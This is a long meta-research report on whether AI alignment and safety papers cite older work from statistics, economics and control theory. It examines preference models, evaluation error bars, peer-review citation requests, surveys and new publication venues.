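More specific terms can mislead too. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), a paper on software that calls language models, "reachability" means whether data from one point in a program can get to another. Ullrich and colleagues note that some machine-learning researchers call a model stable if it handles changes in its data, while control engineers use the word for how a system behaves over time.

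Searching titles for "control" can also miss much of the relevant work. Of the 15 older control works in Bajcsy and Fisac's list, only four have "control" or "controller" in the title. The other 11, including Isaacs, have titles about differential games, reachable sets or collision avoidance, so the search would miss them.

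## Preference models and test scores: earlier work in statistics

Researchers who train language models on human preferences often cite a statistics paper from 1952, sometimes only for its formula. Researchers who test language models have begun to use methods that survey statisticians developed decades ago, but they cite almost no one from that period. Counting references would therefore overstate the influence of older statistics in the first case and understate it in the second.

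### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models learn from people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The usual way to turn those choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answer $i$ has a score of $r_i$ and answer $j$ has a score of $r_j$, the chance that a rater prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}.$$

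Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance, whatever the actual scores are. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which assumes that all raters share one scale. Suppose half the raters put answer A two points ahead of answer B, and the other half put B two points ahead of A. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so the model gives them the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent.

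The model also rules out circular preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

Statisticians wrote about both problems long before anyone trained a chatbot. Cattelan's *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews their work and mentions a 1976 bibliography that listed more than 350 papers on paired comparisons. Dittrich and colleagues showed in 1998 how to let scores depend on who is judging. In 2005, Causeur and Husson gave each item two scores, which allows for circular preferences. In 2011, Strobl and colleagues proposed splitting the judges into groups and fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each.

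Cattelan's main example is a survey of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities two at a time. Of these students, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 were undecided. But the gap was narrower for some students in a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model that took account of their languages and subjects. A student who knew English and French and was studying management had an estimated 46% chance of preferring London and a 41% chance of preferring Paris.

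Ernst Zermelo had already published the model in 1929, before the 1952 paper that is its standard citation. According to Cattelan, the later authors arrived at it independently.

### Citing the formula and questioning it

Of a handful of papers and textbooks from 2025 and 2026 that explain the model, most acknowledge that raters differ. The handful is too small to show how common this is, but the works in it treat the 1952 paper in several ways.

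*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) cites Bradley and Terry in a routine way. It calls their model "commonly used" and goes straight on to the training formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that two reasonable raters may disagree and that some raters reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including a single score per answer and no differences between annotators, and says that real data often violate them. One of the two remedies it mentions is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Plackett–Luce still gives each answer a single score, so it doesn't account for disagreement between annotators.

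Researchers who discuss the assumptions at more length tend to credit recent AI papers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) covers both circular preferences and differences between raters, and attributes the analysis of each to recent work on language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when raters differ, fitting the model also means deciding whose preferences count. It cites four papers for this, all from 2024.

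*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops the assumption of a shared scale and gives each type of person a separate reward function. It uses the Bradley–Terry model within each type and tries to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples. Strobl and colleagues did something fairly similar with groups of judges in 2011.

Knowing the older work might have changed at least one conclusion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that comparisons between two answers can't reveal what types of rater there are, so researchers need rankings of three or more. This presumably applies only if nobody links each person's comparisons. In the earlier example, a tie between A and B could come from indifferent raters or from two opposed camps. If each rater judged the pair twice without remembering the first choice, indifferent raters would repeat their choice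 50% of the time and raters in the opposed camps 79%. Lancaster and Quade published a model for such repeated judgments in 1983. A researcher who knew it might try recording who made each comparison before paying for longer rankings.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain preference training to statisticians. They relate disagreement between raters to older models that give each judge an individual effect, but most of the sources they cite on the shared-scale assumption are from 2024 to 2026.

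A count of references would treat all these papers much alike, because it includes a citation of Bradley and Terry in the same way whether the authors question the model or copy the formula. That one citation can also distort the average age of a paper's references. Suppose a 2026 paper has 50 references, and 49 of them have a mean age of three years. If the other is Bradley and Terry, which is 74 years old, the overall mean rises to 4.4 years.

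### Error bars on test scores

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests in a safety test. If the requests are independent of one another, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 percentage points. But people who write such tests often reword the same request several times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. For groups of $m$ questions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

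$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3, or about 1.73.

| | Independent requests | Groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 72% to 88% | 66% to 94% |
| Equivalent number of independent requests | 100 | 33 |

If a company had promised to release only models that refuse at least 70% of such requests, this model would appear to pass based on the first calculation but might not based on the second.

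Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people from one household or street. Leslie Kish gave the formula in the 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, and related ideas go back to the end of the 19th century. Economists later routinely used *clustered standard errors*, which correct for such groups without assuming that every group has the same size or correlation.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these methods to people who test language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, describes tests of AI models as experiments and says the literature on these tests has "largely ignored" work from other sciences on analysing experiments. The paper compares the simple and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, calculated from the squared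 ratio of the two errors.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple error | Clustered error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |

These tests measure ability, but any safety test with related questions has the same problem. The size of the correction varies a good deal, so evaluators have to calculate it for each test.

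Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so taking the difference on each question removes some of the noise. Under one set of plausible assumptions, a test still needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models.

Nearly everything in Miller's paper applies older statistics, but almost none of that older work appears in its reference list. Only one of the 18 references is from before 2015, a 2010 guide by three economists to designing experiments. For clustered standard errors, Miller cites a 2022 article in an economics journal. The paper would therefore score zero on a count of references to older statistics, lower than a paper that copied the Bradley–Terry formula without comment.

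The statisticians Kuhn and Couch (2025) thought Miller should have gone further. In *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk from the statistical software company Posit, they called Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and argued that generalized linear models, which are about 50 years old, already cover nearly all the designs that AI evaluators use. Miller's formulas also rely on having many questions, while Kuhn and Couch had only 25 programming tasks, each given three times to three models and marked wrong, partly right or right. They easily fitted a standard model for graded outcomes, which put the odds of a better mark for Claude 4 Sonnet at 1.73 times those for GPT-4.1 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 3.26). Because that interval includes 1, which would mean equal odds, the data didn't settle which model was better.

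This criticism concerns the choice of method, not the missing citations. Miller's simpler formulas may also be easier for evaluators to adopt. *evalci* (2026) presents a software package that implements them, along with other routines it describes as decades old. It says that the statistics already existed but evaluators lacked a convenient tool.

*evalci* cites Miller for clustering but gets a detail wrong. It attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to asking a model the same question repeatedly, but the increase came from DROP, where many different questions concern the same passage. Anyone who uses the package will benefit from the older method, but may cite neither Miller nor any statistician.

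### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the *construct validity* of language-model benchmarks, or how well a test captures the quality it is meant to measure. They began with 46,114 articles from six machine-learning and NLP conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. From those, 29 reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

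Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Alignment benchmarks made up only 8.1% of the sample, so the figures describe language-model testing in general. Two people separately reviewed 46 of the articles, and their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Miller's paper came out in November 2024, so the 16.0% describes practice before the paper could have had much effect.

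Bean and colleagues cite at least seven works on psychological and educational measurement from 1947 to 2001 for construct validity, and they turn the ideas into questions for their reviewers. For statistics, they instead cite Miller and other recent papers on AI evaluation. A count limited to the four source fields would miss the older work they used most, because it belongs to psychology.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which cites Bean and colleagues, takes up the same ideas. It applies two principles from a 1959 psychology article to 56 benchmarks: tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should not.

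### What evaluators do in 2026

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends the kind of model that Kuhn and Couch had in mind. It estimates how capable each AI system is and how hard each question is. In the usual version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between capability and difficulty. The formula is the same as in Bradley–Terry, with the question treated as the system's opponent.

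Keller and colleagues' announcement, NIST's *New Report*, says that such models are established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use them. Keller and colleagues also distinguish a system's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. Two systems may differ clearly on the first but not on the second, so evaluators have to state which one their error bars refer to.

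NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests and invited comments until the end of March 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template in which evaluators state how they allowed for uncertainty when they compared models. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers designing, running and debugging automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

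It is harder to tell how far companies follow such advice. No one appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' count for 2026. In Navaie's pilot, only one of ten papers met its standard for complete reporting, but that sample is too small to replace a new count. Anthropic reports in its summary of safety tests that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Readers need error bars to judge whether a difference like that is real or noise.

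OpenAI's blog post on GPT-6 Astra describes the model's scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any setting for how long the model thinks. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the accompanying system card how it ran its tests. Reporting the maximum tends to exaggerate performance even if each score is unbiased. If four settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the best of the four would be about 4 points too high on average. An ordinary error bar around the best score would not correct for this bias.

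## What reviewers and critics say is missing from reference lists

Readers can notice that a reference list omits a work only if they know that work. Conference reviewers look for such gaps in every paper they receive, but they mostly ask for recent work, so formal review probably does little to bring older economics or control theory into safety papers. Critics sometimes point to work that is decades old, but their main examples come from outside the source fields. They also comment only on papers they object to, so their complaints can't show how common such omissions are.

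### What conference reviewers ask authors to add

Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending Missed Citations Identified by Reviewers*, collected 76,143 reviews of 21,598 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. They used reviewers' requests for missing citations to train software that suggests missing references. Reviewers named at least one missing work for 7,528 of the papers (35%), in 9,100 of the reviews (12%).

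The two conferences contributed different kinds of data:

| | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2022 | 2013–2021 |
| Papers included | All submissions (12,072) | Accepted papers only (9,526) |
| Papers for which a reviewer named a missing work | 5,127 (42%) | 2,401 (25%) |
| Reviews that named a missing work | 5,872 of 41,530 (14%) | 3,228 of 34,613 (9%) |

The NeurIPS figure is probably lower partly because it leaves out rejected papers. ICLR's 42% therefore better reflects what happens to an ordinary submission than the overall 35% does.

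Long and colleagues searched the reviews for full references and links, assuming that a reviewer who names a missing work gives one or the other. Their search would miss a comment that said only that a paper ignored control theory. They then looked up the references in databases such as Semantic Scholar and DBLP, which covers only computer science. This step may have excluded some requests for economics books or old engineering articles.

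Over 60% of the works that reviewers requested were recent (no more than three years old at submission), compared with at most 40% of the works that authors had already cited. Reviewers' requests therefore push reference lists towards newer work, but only slightly. Papers that received any request received about 2.5 on average. If an author adds 2.5 works, 60% of them recent, to a list of 40 references that is 40% recent, the recent share rises to 41%.

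Authors may also add recent papers before they submit because they expect reviewers to ask for them. This could affect reference lists more than reviewers' actual requests do, but a count of requests wouldn't show it.

Reviewers ask only for what is missing, and authors are more likely to have missed a paper from last spring than a classic in their own field, so these figures don't mean that reviewers prefer new work. A classic from another field is easier to miss, but reviewers can ask for it only if they know it. They mostly requested papers from leading AI conferences, most often NeurIPS and ICLR. Papers that received requests got, on average, about one for a work more than three years old. Only some of those works can have been ten years old, and probably very few came from economics or control theory.

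The software often failed to predict which works reviewers would request. The best system put 26% of the requested works among its top ten suggestions. Another system scored 21%, although it had scored 76% on the more common task of predicting which paper an author had cited at a particular point in the text. Requested works seem harder to find from a paper's title, abstract and existing references. All these systems date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

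No published analysis of reviewers' requests appears to separate safety papers from other papers. Long and colleagues did not sort submissions by topic. Their data also stop in 2022, and more than half of the safety papers in Silva's count date from 2025.

### Why a reviewer's silence means little

ICLR reviewers' requests to cite missing work were spread across submissions much as they would have been by chance. Each submission had 3.4 reviews on average, and 14% of reviews named a missing work. If every reviewer had the same 14% chance of naming one, whatever the paper, about 41% of submissions would have received a request, and 42% actually did.

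If some papers had badly incomplete reference lists and the rest were fine, several reviewers would have flagged the same papers, and the total would have been lower. There is some sign of this at NeurIPS, where the same calculation gives 30% and the actual figure was 25%. But at ICLR, whether a paper received a request seems to have depended largely on which reviewers it happened to get. The share of papers with a request would then keep rising as more people read each one:

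| Reviewers per paper | Papers with at least one request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 8 | 70% |

The 35% that Long and colleagues found depends on how many reviewers the conferences assign, and some of the requests may have been unreasonable, so the figure is not the share of papers with incomplete references.

A larger classification of review comments also suggests that reviewers leave many topics unmentioned. Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoReviewBench*, used language models to sort the comments on 3,900 NeurIPS and ICLR papers into 23 topics, such as experiments, writing and ethics. On average, one reviewer covered 5.1 of the topics, and a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2.

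One of the 23 topics is comparison with prior work, which was mentioned in 56% of individual reviews and in the combined reviews of 91% of papers. These figures are much higher than Long and colleagues' because the topic is much broader, including praise and requests to test a new method against a rival that the paper already cited. Reviewers who raised the topic gave scores about half a point lower on average than those who didn't, so they probably raised it more often to criticise than to praise.

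Some of that criticism was mistaken. Deng and colleagues looked for comments that authors had disputed, then used the senior reviewer's summary to decide who was right. By this method, 76% of papers had received at least one incorrect comment, and comparisons with prior work were among the most common subjects of these comments. But the method is rough, because doctoral students who checked a sample of the decisions agreed with only 67% of them.

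A separate analysis suggests that reviewers care more about experiments and technical soundness than about references. In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided reviews from the same two conferences into individual points and sorted them into eight kinds, including related work. Points about experiments and technical soundness were the most common in both praise and criticism. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Li and colleagues reported results for safety papers.

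ICLR told its 2026 reviewers to look up any related work and citations that would help them evaluate a paper. It also rejected every 2026 submission that it confirmed had invented references, but those rejections don't help anyone notice when a real work is missing from a reference list.

### What authors do with the requests

Long and colleagues did not report whether authors added the works that reviewers requested. The best evidence on that comes from social science. In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, Stephen (2021) compared the before-review and after-review versions of 40 papers from three journals covering public health, psychology, and research integrity.

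The two versions of these papers contained 3,122 citations, including repeat citations of the same work. Authors added 20.9% of these during review and removed 13.1%. Counting each work once per paper, they added 335 references, or about eight per paper. That is far more than 2.5 requests could produce at a machine-learning conference. Journal authors usually revise a paper over one or more rounds, while conference authors may have only a few days to respond.

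Authors were surprisingly reluctant to add the particular works that reviewers suggested. They made changes in response to 82% of all comments that called for a reply, but the figures for comments about literature varied widely:

| Reviewer's comment | Times made | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested literature to read or cite | 69 | 31 (45%) |
| Said that important background was missing | 43 | 34 (79%) |

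A reviewer who thinks a safety paper has neglected economics might do better to describe the neglected problem than to list articles, because the suggested articles may be irrelevant, while a general complaint lets authors choose their own sources. This is only a guess, since the two kinds of comment may have gone to different kinds of paper. Long and colleagues' search would also have missed most general complaints, because it looked for full references and links.

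Stephen classified all the comments alone and studied only papers that journals had accepted. Authors made some of the changes without prompting, including 11% of the added citations. Stephen recorded the publication year of every reference but did not report how old the added ones were. The study shows that review can change a reference list considerably, but not whether it makes the list older or newer.

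Review can also lead authors to remove citations to older work. About a third of the citations that authors deleted were cut because a reviewer had asked for a shorter text. Conference papers have strict page limits, and a paragraph on the history of an idea is easy to cut.

### Who does the reviewing

Reviewers know their own work best, so they notice when a paper should have cited it more easily than when it should have cited someone else's. In Stephen's sample, at least 13 of the 69 suggestions were for the reviewer's own work. The true number was probably higher, because 37% of the reviewers were anonymous. Authors made changes in response to 7 of these 13 suggestions, compared with 24 of the other 56.

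Citing a reviewer also seems to improve a paper's score. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at ICML and at EC, a conference on economics and computation. It compared scores from reviewers whose work a paper cited with scores from other reviewers, allowing for differences in paper quality and reviewer expertise. A citation raised the expected score from that reviewer by 0.23 points on a five-point scale at EC, and by up to 0.42 points on a six-point scale at ICML.

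An extra point from one reviewer improved a paper's rank by 11% on average, so the 0.23 points for citing a reviewer would be worth 2% or 3%. That reward is small, but authors get it only for citing people currently reviewing for the conference, not for citing, say, an economist who retired in 1990.

The way conferences choose reviewers may matter more. ICML assigned papers partly by comparing their text with reviewers' past papers. A submission about reward hacking will resemble other papers about reward hacking much more than an article on employee bonuses, so an economist who could spot the missing reference is unlikely to receive the submission, even after signing up to review. Differences in vocabulary can hide older work from authors and also keep their papers from reaching reviewers who know that work.

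This problem is less serious at EC, where many reviewers know economics. A safety paper submitted there would be more likely to get a reviewer who has read Holmström and Milgrom. But researchers would probably have to know some economics already to think of submitting there.

### Criticism outside formal review

The forum review whose critic brought up the psychology of mice dates from 2024 and covers four areas of alignment research. Its clearest example is the preprint *AI safety via debate*, which proposes having two AI systems argue about a question while a human judges which gave the more useful information. The idea is that people may be able to judge an argument about a question they couldn't have answered themselves.

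According to the forum review, the preprint omitted roughly two decades of research on formal argumentation. Researchers in that field write exact rules for debates between software agents. The rules specify what counts as a claim, when an agent may challenge or concede a point, and how the winner is decided. The researchers had also studied which strategies lead agents to accept true claims. Others later used this kind of framework to formalise the debate proposal in at least two ways.

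That is good evidence that the older research was relevant, but it doesn't show that the preprint would have reached different conclusions if its authors had known about that research. They did draw on another established field, using complexity theory to argue that a judge with limited time could settle very hard questions by watching a debate.

The person who made the comparison with mice accepted part of the criticism and admitted not having known about the research on argumentation, but objected that related work isn't always relevant. For example, a paper on interpreting deep neural networks needn't discuss how people interpret decision trees, which are much simpler models. The commenter thought papers on learning human preferences were a harder case, because readers want to know how a new method compares with earlier attempts at the same problem.

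The forum reviewer replied that researchers don't have to cite everything of general relevance, but should do a quick search for closely related work using similar keywords. A search for formal models of debate might well have turned up the research on argumentation. A keyword search would work less well for reward hacking, because neither Kerr nor Holmström and Milgrom used the term.

Formal argumentation is a branch of AI and logic, so even this example of a gap lasting decades does not involve one of the source fields. The forum review comes closer to them in two other places:

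- It says that a paper on human values mentioned social choice theory, which economists helped to develop, but dismissed it as inadequate.
- It recommends reachability analysis, the method that control engineers use to find safe sets, but presents it as part of the formal verification of software. A safety researcher who followed this advice might cite computer scientists and never mention a control engineer.

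The complaints about mechanistic interpretability mostly concern much more recent work. *Mechanistic?* gives the example of activation patching, a technique in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see which parts of the model affect its output. A popular 2022 guide credited the technique to a paper from the same year, but other researchers had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

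So the gap was only two years. In another case, a researcher said in 2023 that a newly reported ability of language models reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper. That paper was nine years old, so it counts as older work under the 2015 cut-off but not under the ten-year rule.

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the gaps mainly to the history of the two groups. Mechanistic interpretability began with models that classify images, where its methods were new. When its researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered an area NLP researchers had been studying since at least 2016. Popular guides for newcomers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the first five years.

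Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Reviewers at NLP conferences never saw that work, so they could not ask for the missing references. Many NLP researchers, in turn, did not know that the newcomers existed.

### Why complaints can't give a rate

People rarely post about a paper because its references are good. The forum review does praise one preprint, on open problems in cooperation between AI systems, for covering earlier research well. But nobody knows how many other papers deserved the same praise, so we can't use a list of complaints to calculate what percentage of papers cover earlier research poorly.

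Complaints can't show a trend either. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that one in ten bad omissions leads to a public complaint.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers published | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that omit important older work | 50% | 20% |
| Papers that omit it | 50 | 200 |
| Public complaints | 5 | 20 |

The number of safety papers has grown enormously, so complaints about missing citations could quadruple even if the average paper had become much better at citing older work. A rise in complaints would therefore be weak evidence that citation habits had become worse.

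The chance of a complaint also depends on how many people read a paper and what they know. A famous preprint is more likely to draw a complaint than an obscure one that omits the same work, because more of its readers will know that work. If hardly any control engineers read safety papers, few people will complain about missing control theory, however much is missing.

Formal reviews are better evidence in one respect, because reviewers comment on good papers as well as bad ones, which let Long and colleagues calculate a percentage. But reviewers are also a selected group, and the ICML assignments suggest that the selection probably favours people who have read the same papers as the authors.

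Researchers did test one of the critics' complaints, that interpretability research had little effect on the rest of NLP, by counting citations. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) used a network of 185,384 papers, containing everything published at two leading NLP conferences from 2018 to 2023, the works those papers cited, and the works that cited them. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside interpretability.

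The critics still had a point. Mosbach and colleagues closely examined the most influential papers from other parts of NLP and found that these papers cited interpretability findings but were not driven by them, which a citation count alone would not have shown.

In a survey of 138 people by Mosbach and colleagues, those who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress in NLP lower than other respondents did. People who know a body of research well may be harder to impress. Similarly, an expert in control theory will probably see gaps in a safety paper's reference list that most readers would miss.

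Their citation network can't settle the dispute over mechanistic interpretability. It shows how often other researchers cited interpretability papers, but it doesn't separate the newcomers from the NLP researchers who were already studying interpretability. To test the complaint, someone would have to identify the newcomers' papers and count how many cite earlier NLP work on the same questions.

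## Bridging surveys and new review venues as causes of change

If safety papers have begun to cite more older work from the source fields, a survey may have brought that work to safety researchers' attention, or a new journal or conference may have recruited reviewers who know it. No published study appears to have tested either explanation. The available evidence suggests that one of the broadest alignment surveys includes little older work about reward hacking, and that the new venues are too small and too recent to have changed reference lists across the field.

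A survey could help by saving researchers time and giving them the right vocabulary. A search for "reward hacking" won't find Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 article, but it will find a survey of reward hacking, which could explain the article. A review venue can help once someone has written a paper. Its editors could send a paper on reward hacking to an economist, who might recognise the problem and ask the author to address the earlier work.

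### What one alignment survey passes on

*AI Alignment*, by Ji, Qiu and colleagues, is a survey of the field for beginners, posted as a preprint in October 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. It divides alignment research into four areas: learning from feedback, learning under distributional shift, assurance (checking that a system is aligned) and governance. None of these matches a source field, although learning from feedback includes preference modelling, whose standard formula comes from statistics.

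Their main discussion of reward hacking cites 14 works. The table compares it with the part of *Concrete Problems* on the same subject.

| | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Ji and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited on reward hacking | 26 | 14 |
| At least ten years old when cited | 5 | 2 |
| Of these: from a source field | 3 | 0 |
| Median reference age (years) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Mean reference age (years) | 5.4 | 5.4 |

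The mean ages are the same, but the survey's two older references, from 1999 and 2011, both come from AI research. Someone who learned about reward hacking from this discussion would see less of the older work than someone who read the paper from seven years earlier.

A reader could still reach the source fields in two steps. For more examples, Ji and colleagues cite a list by Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The list includes Sims's creatures that moved by falling over. Ji and colleagues also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a principal and an agent, which uses the economists' terms.

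Just before discussing reward hacking, Ji and colleagues cite a 2001 article by Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis from a control engineering journal. They also cite a textbook by Martin Puterman, which they date to 2014 although it first came out in 1994. Both references support the mathematical framework for learning from rewards. A program would probably count the article as older control theory, although it has nothing to do with safe sets or overrides.

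Ji and colleagues set out to summarise alignment research, so they were not obliged to cover economics. But a survey can only help people find older work that it mentions.

### Testing whether a survey changed what people cite

To test a survey's effect, a researcher could pick an older work that the survey names and plot how many safety papers cited it each year, before and after the survey appeared. The researcher would also need to plot similar older works that the survey doesn't name. Without them, a rise in citations caused by the field's growth could easily be mistaken for an effect of the survey.

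| | Year before the survey | Year after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers published | 500 | 2,000 |
| Papers citing the named work | 10 (2.0%) | 60 (3.0%) |
| Papers citing a similar, unnamed work | 10 (2.0%) | 50 (2.5%) |

Citations of the work named in the survey rose sixfold, from 10 to 60. The number of safety papers quadrupled, so the count would have reached 40 even if authors' citation habits hadn't changed. Citations of the work the survey didn't name reached 50, perhaps because more economists had started writing about safety. The survey might therefore explain 10 of the 50 additional citations.

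Even those 10 could be due to chance. The named work's citations grew by a factor of 6 and the other work's by a factor of 5, a ratio of 1.2. If citations arrive independently, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.46 to 3.1, so the survey could have had a large effect, no effect or a negative one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small counts in the year before.

Following more works would narrow the interval. With 50 named and 50 unnamed works, all with these same counts, it would run from 1.05 to 1.37. The true interval would be wider, because authors who cite one economist often cite several, so the citations aren't independent.

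Survey writers tend to choose works that others are already discussing. If citations of a work were climbing before a survey named it, they might have kept climbing without the survey. A researcher would need several earlier years of data and should compare the work with others that the survey didn't name but whose citations had been rising at a similar rate. Matching them only on the number of citations in the year before the survey would not be enough.

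The date of the survey can also be unclear. Ji and colleagues had posted a fourth version of their preprint by February 2024, and they promised further updates to it and to a companion website. The researcher would have to check when each older work first appeared in the survey.

A successful survey could reduce citations of the works it describes, because authors may cite the survey instead. Suppose 30 more researchers use an economist's result in their papers after reading about it in a survey, but 20 of them cite only the survey. The plot would show only 10 new citations. To find the other 20 uses, someone would have to read the papers that cite the survey.

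Another useful check is whether the additional citations come from papers that cite the survey. If nearly all of them come from papers that don't, the survey is a less likely cause, though authors can use a survey without citing it.

The reward hacking discussion in Ji and colleagues' survey would be no use for testing whether bridging surveys affect citations to older economics work, because it names no such work to track. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's bridging paper would be a better choice because it names several economists.

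### Workshop review and the ODYSSEY conference

One of the new venues was partly a response to the criticism that safety researchers ignore older work. The organisers of ILIAD (2025), a conference series on alignment theory, described its proceedings as a bridge between the Alignment Forum and academia. They wrote that some academics think alignment researchers keep "re-inventing the wheel" and neglect earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to face hard problems. The organisers saw substantial truth in many criticisms from both sides.

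Their first attempt at review was not well suited to finding older work. The first issue contained nine workshop papers from a 2024 conference with about 120 attendees. The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random. They later counted this among their mistakes, because people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. The process also took more than eight months.

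If one submitter in 20 knew the economics of incentives, a paper on reward hacking with two reviewers chosen at random from the submitters would have had just under a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of getting at least one reviewer who knew the subject. An editor who knew whom to ask could have invited one.

There is little other evidence about review at safety workshops. The people behind the Alignment journal, a newer venue, say that workshops sometimes support good alignment research but filter papers poorly. They give no data and had an obvious reason to stress the weaknesses of existing venues. No published analysis appears to show how often workshop reviewers ask authors to cite older work.

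The second ILIAD conference, ODYSSEY, took place in Berkeley in August 2025. The announcement listed topics such as scalable oversight, safety by debate and agent foundations (the study of what an agent is and how it should reason). The organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, they also offered one reviewer $100 to write a *reviewer abstract*, which appears alongside the authors' abstract. The total came to about $850 per paper.

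The reviewer was instructed to cover a paper's strengths, weaknesses and "relationship to prior art", where appropriate, but the instructions did not mention other disciplines. The organisers have republished three of the results as examples.

| Paper | Earlier work in the reviewer abstract | Names work from a source field? |
|---|---|---|
| *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* | Results on random neural networks; a conjecture about circuits by Neyman and colleagues | No |
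| *Communication & Trust* | Yudkowsky on how to judge decision procedures; a recent framework from alignment research | No |
| *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence* | Unnamed work on how data divides into tasks | No |

None of the three abstracts mentions work from a source field. Decision theory overlaps with economics, but the ideas mentioned in the abstract for *Communication & Trust* come from the alignment community. The abstract for the first paper comes closest. In it, the reviewer calls the main result a fairly straightforward extension of known results. Those results go back to Radford Neal's work in the 1990s, which many people would count as statistics, but the reviewer does not mention him.

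Three examples are far too few to judge the scheme. A count of 0 out of 3 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 70% even if the organisers had picked the abstracts at random, but they chose them to show how useful the format can be. None of the papers is about incentives, safe control or testing, so there may have been little older work from the source fields to mention.

The abstracts show that the format can give readers information that a reference list can't. A reference list may include an earlier result without revealing that the new paper adds only a little to it. If a reviewer used an abstract to compare a paper with work in economics, readers would learn about that work even if the paper didn't cite it, but a count of references would miss this.

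### The Alignment journal

The same people helped plan the Alignment journal, announced in 2026. They chose a journal over a conference partly to draw heavily on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. Conferences often recruit reviewers from among the people who submit papers, which makes it harder to reach people outside the field.

Those outsiders are hard to find. A program that follows citations won't find an economist to review a paper on reward hacking if safety authors don't cite economists. The Alignment journal therefore plans for its editors to ask LLMs to suggest reviewers, including people with no citations or colleagues in common with the authors. An LLM might recognise that papers on reward hacking and on employee bonuses concern the same problem. The organisers call their early trials promising but have published no figures.

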